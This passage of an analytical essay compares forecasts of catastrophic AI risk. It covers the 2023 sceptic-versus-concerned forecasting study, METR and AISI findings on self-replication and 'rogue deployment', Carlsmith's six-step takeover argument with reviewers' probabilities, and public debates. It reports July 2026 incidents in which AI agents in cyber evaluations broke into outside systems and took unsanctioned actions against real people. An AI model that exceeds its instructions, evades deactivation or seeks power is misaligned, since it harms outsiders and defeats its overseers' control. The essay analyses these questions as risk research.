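| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.17%. The expected gap on the log scale is then

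0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401 ≈ 0.466

Before rounding, that is 5.35% smaller than the present gap. Rosenberg and colleagues take 5.35% off the gap in percentage points and report a fall from 22.7 to 21.48, but the 5.35% applies to the log scale. A weighted average of the two possible gaps in points is about 21.7, a fall of one point.

Even this small convergence depends on whose forecast of the evaluators' finding is better. If the chance that evaluators find these abilities is 31.5%, as Yael forecasts, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster doesn't expect their estimate to change on average. If the chance is 15%, as Blake forecasts, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The pair therefore converge in expectation only if Yael's forecast is too high. If evaluators do find these abilities, the gap widens.

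Blake's reaction was unusually small for a sceptic. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group's median would be 25%. The concerned group's median would then be 25 times the sceptics', down from 250 times, but still 24 percentage points higher.

### What would have moved each side

The table gives the groups' median answers to ten of the questions. The medians in a row don't have to be consistent with one another, partly because not everyone answered every question.

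| Event by about 2030 | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate (if yes / if no) | Sceptics' risk estimate (if yes / if no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
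| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% / 0.3% | 20% / 20.9% | 1% / 0.1% |
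| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Among the questions with deadlines around 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the concerned group, these were alignment researchers, who try to give AI systems the intended goals. For the sceptics, they were superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. That makes sense, but it doesn't identify what evidence would lead the first of those colleagues to change their mind.

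Beyond that, the concerned group mostly looked for progress or failure in alignment. Its median estimate would fall to 2% if experts chosen by the group agreed that a theoretical solution existed, and to 8% if researchers could build a capable language model that never described violence, whatever the input. Several participants explained that the violence itself hardly mattered to them. The second condition required strong theoretical grounds for trusting the model, which would mean that researchers understood language models far better than they do.

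The main exception was a declared war between major powers, which would raise the concerned group's median to 40%. Many of its members evidently expected geopolitical destabilisation to make an AI catastrophe more likely. However, states seldom declare war formally, so even a very destructive conflict might not count as a declared war.

The sceptics wanted demonstrations of danger. They had argued that killing everyone would be very hard and that AI systems wouldn't seek power by default, and their most informative questions tested those two claims. Their estimate would rise most, to 1.3%, after two AI-caused disasters within three years. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second 100,000 people or $10 billion. The median sceptic gave the pair of disasters a 0.25% chance. The organisers specified that a terrorist's bioweapon would count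 if AI had made it much more dangerous, so the answer could be yes because of an AI-enabled pandemic, without any system going rogue.

A slowdown would also reassure sceptics. Their median estimate would halve to 0.05% if annual corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, because a delay would make any dangerous period more likely to begin after 2100.

These figures are less stable than they look. On the question about two disasters, the concerned group's median estimate if the answer was yes was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version, so a yes raised their estimate of the risk in one version and lowered it in the other. People who thought for longer may have decided that such disasters would force governments to act, but the change could also come from different people answering the two versions. Chance also affects the rankings, because each group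 had only 11 people. When the researchers resampled the answers, the concerned group's top questions mostly kept their places, but much of the order lower down the sceptics' list was noise.

### Questions that mattered to neither side, or would drive them apart

Six questions had no value of information for the median person in either group:

- whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
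- whether AI would write published review articles and top-ten phone apps on its own
- whether concern about AI would divide along party lines in the United States
- whether the US government would require testing before deployment
- whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence in AI models
- whether at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other scientists would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents seek resources and their own survival

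The last two are surprising, because both groups considered instrumental convergence important. One concerned participant thought examples would be so easy to produce that they would mean little, and another objected that the result would depend on who judged them. So participants may have rejected the wording of these questions while still caring about the subject. Many saw no clear link between economic growth and the risk, and some pointed out that the United States had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s without AI.

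The question most likely to widen the gap was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would halve their estimates. The middle pair on this question was Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, and Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if the answer was yes and rise to 33.8% if it was no. Claire's wouldn't change in either case. Because both thought a yes unlikely, the study's measure gave most of the weight to the outcome in which Riley becomes more worried, so their disagreement grows by 10.33% in expectation.

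Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would ignore the result. One explained that the alignment researchers thought very differently and had failed to convince them so far, so it might not matter if those researchers changed their minds. Citing respected alignment researchers is therefore unlikely to persuade many sceptics.

The only question with a much later deadline was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. It was the most informative question for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum, and it also tended to widen the gap. The concerned group's median probability for such growth was 43%, the sceptics' was 2%, and the two groups' ranges didn't overlap. The participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. If it happened, ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't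 change their estimates. Some thought an AI-driven boom would show that people could control very capable systems, while others thought it would show that such systems had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why no question did better. Events before 2030 can reveal only so much about the following 70 years, and the participants may have missed better questions. People may also imagine different events from the same words. If the question supposes that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person might picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a laboratory test that meets the definition on a technicality. They could then give very different answers even if they would react in the same way to any particular event.

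### Can AI replicate and avoid being switched off?

The question about evaluators named ARC Evals (now METR), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, but findings by organisations with similar aims would also count. The answer would be yes only if evaluators demonstrated all three abilities in real-world conditions or close simulations of them.

RepliBench, a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures skills an AI system would need to copy itself. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI published results for five leading models. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto other computers and keep their access. AISI found several of these capabilities improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. It said even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model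 could replicate in practice, or would try to without being asked.

Those results don't amount to a yes. They suggest that models were closer to acquiring resources than to surviving attempts to remove them. The results are also about a year old, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes fast increases in self-replication capabilities.

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to some information that isn't public. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion, that agents at AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs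 autonomously without people's knowledge.

According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR also believed that agents from that period couldn't have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company. Investigators can probably switch off an agent they can find, so this counts against the third ability in the 2023 question. The main conclusion also falls short of a yes because "plausibly" is weaker than a firm conclusion that models have the ability, and because a small group of agents running unnoticed on a company's own computers hasn't shown that it can survive elsewhere.

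On this evidence, the question was still open in the spring of 2026. Its wording could also cause a dispute later, because evading deactivation could mean at least two things. An AI system might qualify if it had enough copies on rented computers that switching off one didn't stop the rest. A stricter evaluator might require it to keep running on secure machines while their owners tried to remove it, which is much harder. The rules leave the standard to the evaluators, and a panel of experts decides if several organisations disagree.

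The interim evidence still fits the concerned group's expectations better. In 2023, that group's median probability of a yes by 2030 was 25%, while the sceptics' was 1%. Someone who gave 1% would presumably have been more surprised to hear, with almost five years left, that agents could plausibly start even a small rogue deployment. But participants gave probabilities only for a full yes, so we can't tell from their answers how much a partial result should change their views.

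If the concerned group is right about how likely a full yes is, the sceptics can expect to learn far more from this question than they thought. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' value of information using the concerned group's higher probabilities of a yes, the median for this question rose about 120-fold. They suggest that such differences are good opportunities for bets between the two sides.

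Even a definite yes might not make everyone more worried. One concerned participant would raise their estimate by ten percentage points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Another would become a little less worried, because a yes would mean evaluators were good enough to catch the problem by 2030. A sceptic with the pseudonym James thought that the abilities might be very weak, that the answer could be yes without an AI harming anyone, and that a yes would probably prompt people to strengthen their safeguards.

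### A mathematical result and a testing rule

The 2023 question about mathematics was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute set a $1 million prize for each of the seven Millennium problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal AI system had solved one of them, and published a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time even from a smooth start.

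Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes about 10,000 AI agents working on the problem at once. OpenAI says they reached the solution after 88 hours and spent another 17 translating it into Lean, a computer language for checking proofs. The Clay Institute lists four statements that would settle the problem, and OpenAI considers two of them proved.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the Navier-Stokes problem as solved, though "not without controversy". NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?* said mathematicians were expected to check the result further before regarding it as settled. It also described separate work by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, mathematicians who solved a related equation without using OpenAI's products. A hidden gap in the reasoning is unlikely because Lean, a proof-checking program, checks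 every step, but people still have to confirm that the statement given to Lean matches the Clay Institute's problem.

If the proof stands, the answer to the 2023 question is very probably yes. Strictly, a yes requires a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy to agree that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the solution.

This is one of the few questions on which the sceptics expected more from AI than the concerned group did. Their median chance of a yes was 20%, compared with 10%, so a yes would favour their forecast by a factor of two. It would not support their low estimate of catastrophe, however, because neither group thought the answer mattered much to the overall risk. The sceptics' median estimate of that risk was 0.12% after a yes and 0.1% after a no, and the concerned group's was slightly lower after a yes.

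A solution in 2026 might still deserve more weight than those answers imply. The question counted a proof in 2026 the same as one in late 2029, but the earlier date is stronger evidence of rapid progress. Participants who thought the danger depended on how soon AI far surpassed people would have reason to consider the date as well as the proof.

The groups disagreed much more about whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. The concerned group's median estimate was 80% and the sceptics' was 10%, the widest gap in the table. Yet learning the answer wouldn't change either group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A testing requirement might reduce the danger, but it might also mean that AI had become alarming enough for the government to act, and the two effects could cancel out.

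Voluntary tests wouldn't satisfy the question's wording, and a state law probably wouldn't either, because the regulation had to come from the US government. An order like the one in June 2026 that stopped foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models wouldn't count either, since it restricted access to models already released. But the wording left open which systems the rule had to cover and how demanding the tests had to be, so a literal reading might allow a narrow rule for medical devices that use AI. If a panel accepted such a rule, the concerned group would be credited with an accurate forecast even though most developers of general-purpose AI faced no new requirement.

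### Unauthorised actions in July 2026

The incidents of July 2026 are closer to the evidence the sceptics had asked for. AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into another company's systems. On 28 July, AISI detected an incident during one of its own routine cyber evaluations, in which it had run one security challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

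Agents exceeded their instructions in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, so a single freak error can't explain the behaviour. But 8% isn't an estimate of how often AI agents do this in general, because all the runs used the same challenge, which required cyber security skill, and agents doing office work might behave very differently.

No 2023 question matches these events exactly. The closest was whether AI developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own systems, which had cost at least $10 million to build, after it showed power-seeking behaviour such as hacking on its own initiative. AISI's incident can't settle this by itself, because the question required action by a developer and AISI was testing the models. The OpenAI incident is a better candidate, but the answer would depend on whether the agents' conduct counted as autonomous during a hacking test, and on what OpenAI then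 did to the model. Stopping a group of agents, pausing a model and deleting it are different responses, and the question didn't specify how long a system had to stay disabled.

The incidents fall well short of the question's threshold for a large-scale disaster, which was more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days.

A sceptic who reasoned as James did in 2023 could find AISI's account fairly reassuring. The security team contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, which fits the sceptics' view that people will respond when AI misbehaves. The agents were also working on an assigned challenge, and going beyond its limits may have been a reckless way of completing it rather than a sign of a hostile goal. And a system that takes unsanctioned actions is not a rogue AI unless it also resists correction.

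Someone in the concerned group could answer that the hour began only when AISI discovered the activity, which may have started much earlier. AISI calls the activity "sustained". The agents also affected outsiders during a test that AI security specialists were running, and a less careful organisation might have noticed later or not at all. People who believe in instrumental convergence expect dangerous behaviour from systems with almost any goal, so it matters little to them that the agents were pursuing an assigned task.

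The incident fits both readings, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them. It does count against sceptics who expected agents to stay within their instructions unless someone deliberately misused them, and equally against anyone who expected the first serious violations to go undetected.

The 2023 answers suggest that the incidents would leave most of the gap in place. If a panel concluded that a developer had tried to disable a power-seeking system, the median estimate of catastrophe would be 30% in the concerned group and 0.2% among the sceptics, still a 150-fold difference. Both groups would have become more worried.

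Those figures are people's predictions of their own reactions, and such predictions can be wrong. The biosecurity forecasters of 2025, for example, may have reacted less to a virology test result than they had expected to. People could also react more strongly than they predicted, since reading about a hypothetical break-in is different from watching a real one. The researchers never asked for estimates that assumed several surprises at once, so we can't tell from the answers how a participant would respond to a Millennium Prize proof and two security incidents within three months. New forecasts from the same 22 people would be the most direct test.

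## One argument for rogue AI, many readers: Carlsmith's six steps and their reviewers

Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration each gave a single probability of catastrophe, so their answers don't show which part of the argument they disagree about. An earlier report by Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, makes this easier to see. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to a rogue AI catastrophe into six steps and gives a probability for each. Twelve reviewers and a panel of superforecasters later gave their own probabilities for the same steps.

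### The argument

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to pursue objectives. They understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

The deadline for every step is 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, and the last column multiplies them together.

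| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
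| AI systems permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Of the steps from building such systems to catastrophe, Carlsmith was least confident that alignment would be difficult and that a takeover would occur. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. They can train against any power-seeking they observe, limit what the system can do and test it before release. Those precautions could fail if a system pretended to be safe, or if a company under pressure from competitors released one it didn't trust.

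Damage of $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of a takeover in which humanity loses all its power. Carlsmith thought a failure on that scale might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors. He also thought a world where AI had already done that much damage would be in serious trouble.

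Carlsmith loosely follows Toby Ord's broader definition of existential catastrophe, so a takeover that left billions of people alive could count, though it would not in the 2023 study. The report excludes both misuse and harm from misaligned systems that don't seek power.

Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the 5%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't give his reasons there and left the six original probabilities unchanged. Fairly small changes to those probabilities can produce a rise of about that size, since raising both of the 40% figures to 57% doubles the total.

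### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy published reviews by twelve people, including philosophers, AI safety researchers and forecasters. Its *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for rough probabilities and acknowledged that some claims were imprecise. Reviewers could also give an overall estimate that differed from the product of their six answers.

| Reviewer | Feasible | Incentives | Hard to align | $1 trillion damage | Takeover | Catastrophe | Overall |
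|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | – | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
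| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares regrouped the steps. He gave a 95% probability that alignment would be difficult, assuming only that the systems were feasible, and a 95% probability of catastrophe after that. The computer scientist may have misread the last step, and the answer on feasibility is ambiguous.

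The median overall estimate was about 2.8%, not far below Carlsmith's 5%, but the highest was nearly four million times the lowest. Even without the two lowest, the estimates differed by a factor of about 190.

Small differences at each step can produce gaps like this. Someone who gives each of the six steps a 90% probability gets a 53% chance of catastrophe. At 80% a step the result is 26%, at 50% it is 1.6%, and at 20% it is 0.0064%. The 90% and 20% cases differ by a factor of 4.5 at each step and about 8,300 overall.

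Garfinkel and Kokotajlo show the same effect with real answers. Their largest disagreement was over the difficulty of alignment, where Kokotajlo's probability was five times Garfinkel's. Multiplying the ratios between their answers, from feasibility to catastrophe, gives

2.6 × 1.1 × 5 × 1.8 × 3.2 × 1.3 ≈ 107

Garfinkel doubted the instrumental convergence hypothesis as Carlsmith stated it and thought developers might find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power. Kokotajlo expected alignment to be difficult and saw many ways the world might never get a useful warning.

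The reviewers' disagreement is spread across several steps. Leaving out Soares and the two lowest estimates, answers differed by a factor of nine or more on whether such systems would be feasible and whether they would do $1 trillion of damage, and by a factor of about five on alignment and on takeover. Reviewers were much closer on incentives and on whether a takeover would be a catastrophe. Thorstad's probabilities for alignment difficulty and takeover were far below almost everyone else's. He wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that people would lose power permanently.

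Reviewers can also reach the same overall estimate while disagreeing about the steps. Wallace and the software engineer both put the risk at 2%. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070, but that misaligned ones, if people built them, would almost certainly do enormous damage. The engineer thought the systems were very likely to be feasible by then, but gave misaligned ones only a 10% chance of doing that much damage, expecting people to learn from early failures. If the systems became feasible tomorrow and both reviewers kept their other answers, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to about 2.5%.

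However, most of the gap would remain even if the reviewers agreed about timing. If they all accepted that the systems were feasible and kept their other answers, Soares's estimate would be about 90% and Garfinkel's 1.35%, still a 67-fold difference.

Some of the disagreement was about whether a future run by AI systems that escaped correction would be bad, which is a question of values that forecasting skill can't settle. Aschenbrenner gave the last step only 50%, partly because the systems' values might be only slightly different from ours, or even better. Tarsney thought that people might turn out to have been wrong to withhold power from the systems.

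### The superforecasters' assessment

Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one of them, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, first answered the questions alone in September 2022. They then discussed them on a shared platform with other superforecasters, and everyone could revise their answers a final time in May 2023.

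| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters' final answers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Hard to align | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| $1 trillion damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Takeover | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' final medians are higher than Carlsmith's for the first three steps, including the difficulty of alignment. Multiplying their medians for the first four steps gives about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does $1 trillion of damage by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%. They disagree much more about whether damage on that scale would lead to existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's figures imply a 38% chance that it would, and the superforecasters' imply 2%. LEAP's forecasters also thought a serious AI accident fairly likely and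 a global catastrophe much less likely.

Part of that difference comes from the last step, which Carlsmith's 2023 response, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, treats as largely a question of ethics. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for that step, their overall estimate would have risen from 2% to just under 5%. Most of the disagreement would remain, because they put the chance of a takeover at 5% and he put it at 40%.

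Between the two rounds, despite discussion, the superforecasters' medians moved further above Carlsmith's on the first three steps and further below his on the last three. Their overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%, while the product of their six medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. As in the earlier studies, medians from separate questions need not be consistent, and new people had also joined, so it is unclear whether the discussion left the group more or less worried.

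The superforecasters also disagreed with one another. When they answered alone, their probabilities for $1 trillion of damage ranged from 0.001% to 100%, and one put the overall risk at 15%.

Carlsmith became somewhat less confident in his own view after seeing the results. He accepted that low estimates from superforecasters had to lower his confidence if high ones would have raised it. But he didn't change his view much, because the written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how much the superforecasters' record counted on long-run questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was.

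Samotsvety, another successful forecasting team, discussed the same report section by section over several weekly meetings. Its members include Lifland and a few superforecasters. In 2022, eleven members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, with individual answers from 3% to 91.5%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 1%, because the deadline is thirty years later than Carlsmith's and the question didn't require all six steps. The team also had more ties to effective altruism than most forecasters, but the five members who hadn't been highly engaged in the movement before joining still gave 14%.

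### Does multiplying steps push the answer down?

Several reviewers objected to the method itself. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classifies Carlsmith's model as conjunctive, meaning that the catastrophe happens only if every condition holds. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough.

Critics say long chains of steps invite an error that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the "multiple stage fallacy". They argue, in part, that people struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. If AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, then safety tests, regulators and warnings have all failed, and a forecaster should expect more failures than seem likely today. Someone who answers the takeover question with today's institutions in mind will give too low a figure.

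People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, and *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* explains how this can distort the overall probability. Suppose someone splits a claim that is 90% likely into twenty parts and treats them as independent. Giving each part 95% sounds confident, but the product is only 36%. Each part would need about 99.5% for the product to be 90%.

Finally, a catastrophe could happen by a route that skips one of the steps. For example, someone might release a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to use. Carlsmith accepts that such routes exist, so he treats his total as a minimum and would add a percentage point or two for them.

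Soares, writing as So8res (2022), thinks the omission is much more serious. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* argues that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that avoiding them requires steering a narrow course. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. In the 2021 discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a reader made a related complaint that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. This shows that a low estimate is also a confident claim, though not that the estimate is wrong.

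In the method's defence, the multiplication rule is always correct, provided each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. If a catastrophe needs six things to happen, it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. Forgetting this is the conjunction fallacy, which may also have affected the AI Impacts surveys. Someone who estimates the risk of a takeover directly may picture the whole sequence and never ask whether anyone would stop it halfway. Carlsmith points out that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen. He also had a general doubt about his argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go".

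Disjunctive arguments can err in the opposite direction. Ten independent routes to disaster, each given a cautious 10%, imply a 65% chance of disaster. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* applies the original criticism to a disjunctive argument, which holds that about two dozen things change between AI failures people can correct and fatal ones, leaving a tiny chance of avoiding disaster. As in Carlsmith's report, the result depends on how the arguer divides up the possibilities.

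Carlsmith checked his estimate in two ways. A version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also came to about 5%, and a version that asked how likely things were to go well gave about 95%. These are weak tests, because he was used to thinking in the original six steps and deliberately kept his answers consistent. A better test would randomly assign people to different versions.

The reviews contain some evidence that multiplying steps can lower an estimate. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. One superforecaster's answers multiply to about 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. Another's multiply to less than 0.01%, but their overall estimate was 5%. For most of the other reviewers the two figures roughly agree, though these reviewers may just have used the product as their overall estimate.

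A bias that lowered everyone's product would make the typical estimate too low, but it wouldn't explain why people answering the same questions gave such different estimates. The six steps helped to identify where particular people disagreed but didn't bring their estimates together. Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who all objected that the structure biased estimates downwards, also gave the three highest. They may have noticed a flaw that the others missed, or they may have disliked a method that tends to give lower numbers than they believe. Lifland still reached a high estimate using the method. His 30% is the product of his six answers, and it is about 75 times Garfinkel's product.

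## Public debates and written exchanges

People have also argued about AI catastrophe on stage and in long written exchanges. Speakers mainly try to persuade the audience, many of whom may be new to the subject. An opponent who has already heard and rejected the arguments is harder to persuade.

### Persuading an audience

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian debating series, held a public debate in Toronto on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (*Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion. The AI researchers Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it.

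The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four beforehand about their main arguments. Bengio expected that once many people had access to AI smarter than humans, someone would cause a catastrophe with it, through malice or by mistake. He also argued that instrumental convergence might lead AI to try to control people. Tegmark described three routes to disaster: rogue AI, deliberate misuse, and a gradual loss of control as companies, armies and governments compete.

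LeCun called AI safety an engineering problem and said asking for a solution now was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He argued that people would design AI without any desire to dominate and wouldn't build it if they couldn't make it safe. Mitchell said AI systems had no desires of their own, and that institutions and technologies would protect society from sudden shocks. She thought misuse was the only plausible route to extinction, but doubted that AI would give anyone a powerful new way to cause it.

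The two sceptics also disagreed with each other. In *Munk AI debate* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who supported the motion, writes that LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, while Mitchell didn't expect dangerous AI in the foreseeable future. LeCun told Griffiths that large language models would be "intrinsically unsafe" if they reached human level, but he wasn't worried because he expected more controllable designs to replace them within five years. A listener who agreed with LeCun about the danger, but thought language models would reach human level before they were replaced, had a good reason to vote for the motion.

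Byrnes argues that the speakers often talked past each other. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. In Byrnes's analogy, an outsider can say that fires seldom spread across a whole city, but the head of the fire department has to treat the possibility as extremely serious. Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Byrnes points out that this assumes the risk of extinction is tiny, which was the question under debate.

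Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The organisers first gave the final vote as 61% to 39%, then corrected it to 64% to 36%. They declared the sceptics the winners by a swing of three percentage points, although Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported four, perhaps because of rounding.

The count isn't reliable enough to show that anyone was persuaded. Karl von Wendt, another supporter of the motion, explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that the voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected votes by email. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied. If 44% of the motion's supporters and 50% of its opponents had replied, support would have fallen from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind.

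Alternatively, many people may have changed their minds in both directions. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinion, but that figure is the net swing. If a tenth of each side had switched, support would also have fallen to about 64%, because more people would have left the larger side. The two teams would then have been equally persuasive, and 10% of the audience would have changed sides.

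A yes-or-no vote also gives little information about probabilities. The motion had no deadline and no threshold for how likely a catastrophe must be to count as a threat, so a listener whose estimate fell from 60% to 20% could have voted for it both times. The speakers' estimates were much further apart than that. According to von Wendt, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Von Wendt also listed Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10–50%, until Bengio replied that this was the chance of superhuman AI, based on a show of hands at a workshop.

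At Harvard University on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's most worried reviewers, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of anonymous surveys that measured listeners' probabilities before and after the event.

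Listeners answered AI Impacts' general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, with the added assumption that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. Of the about 180 people who attended, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, but only 89 answered both.

Those 89 started with a mean estimate of 50.5%, about three times the AI Impacts mean for AI researchers in 2023. After the event, it was 56.9%. Twenty-nine people had raised their estimates, six had lowered them and 54 had stayed in the same range. The size of the change depended on how much people said they already knew about the arguments:

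| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern suggests that the arguments move people most the first time they hear them. That would help explain why an hour at Harvard moved newcomers by 12 points, while eight weeks in the 2023 adversarial collaboration hardly moved the sceptics. However, the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds may have decided that they hadn't known much before, which would produce part of the same pattern. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

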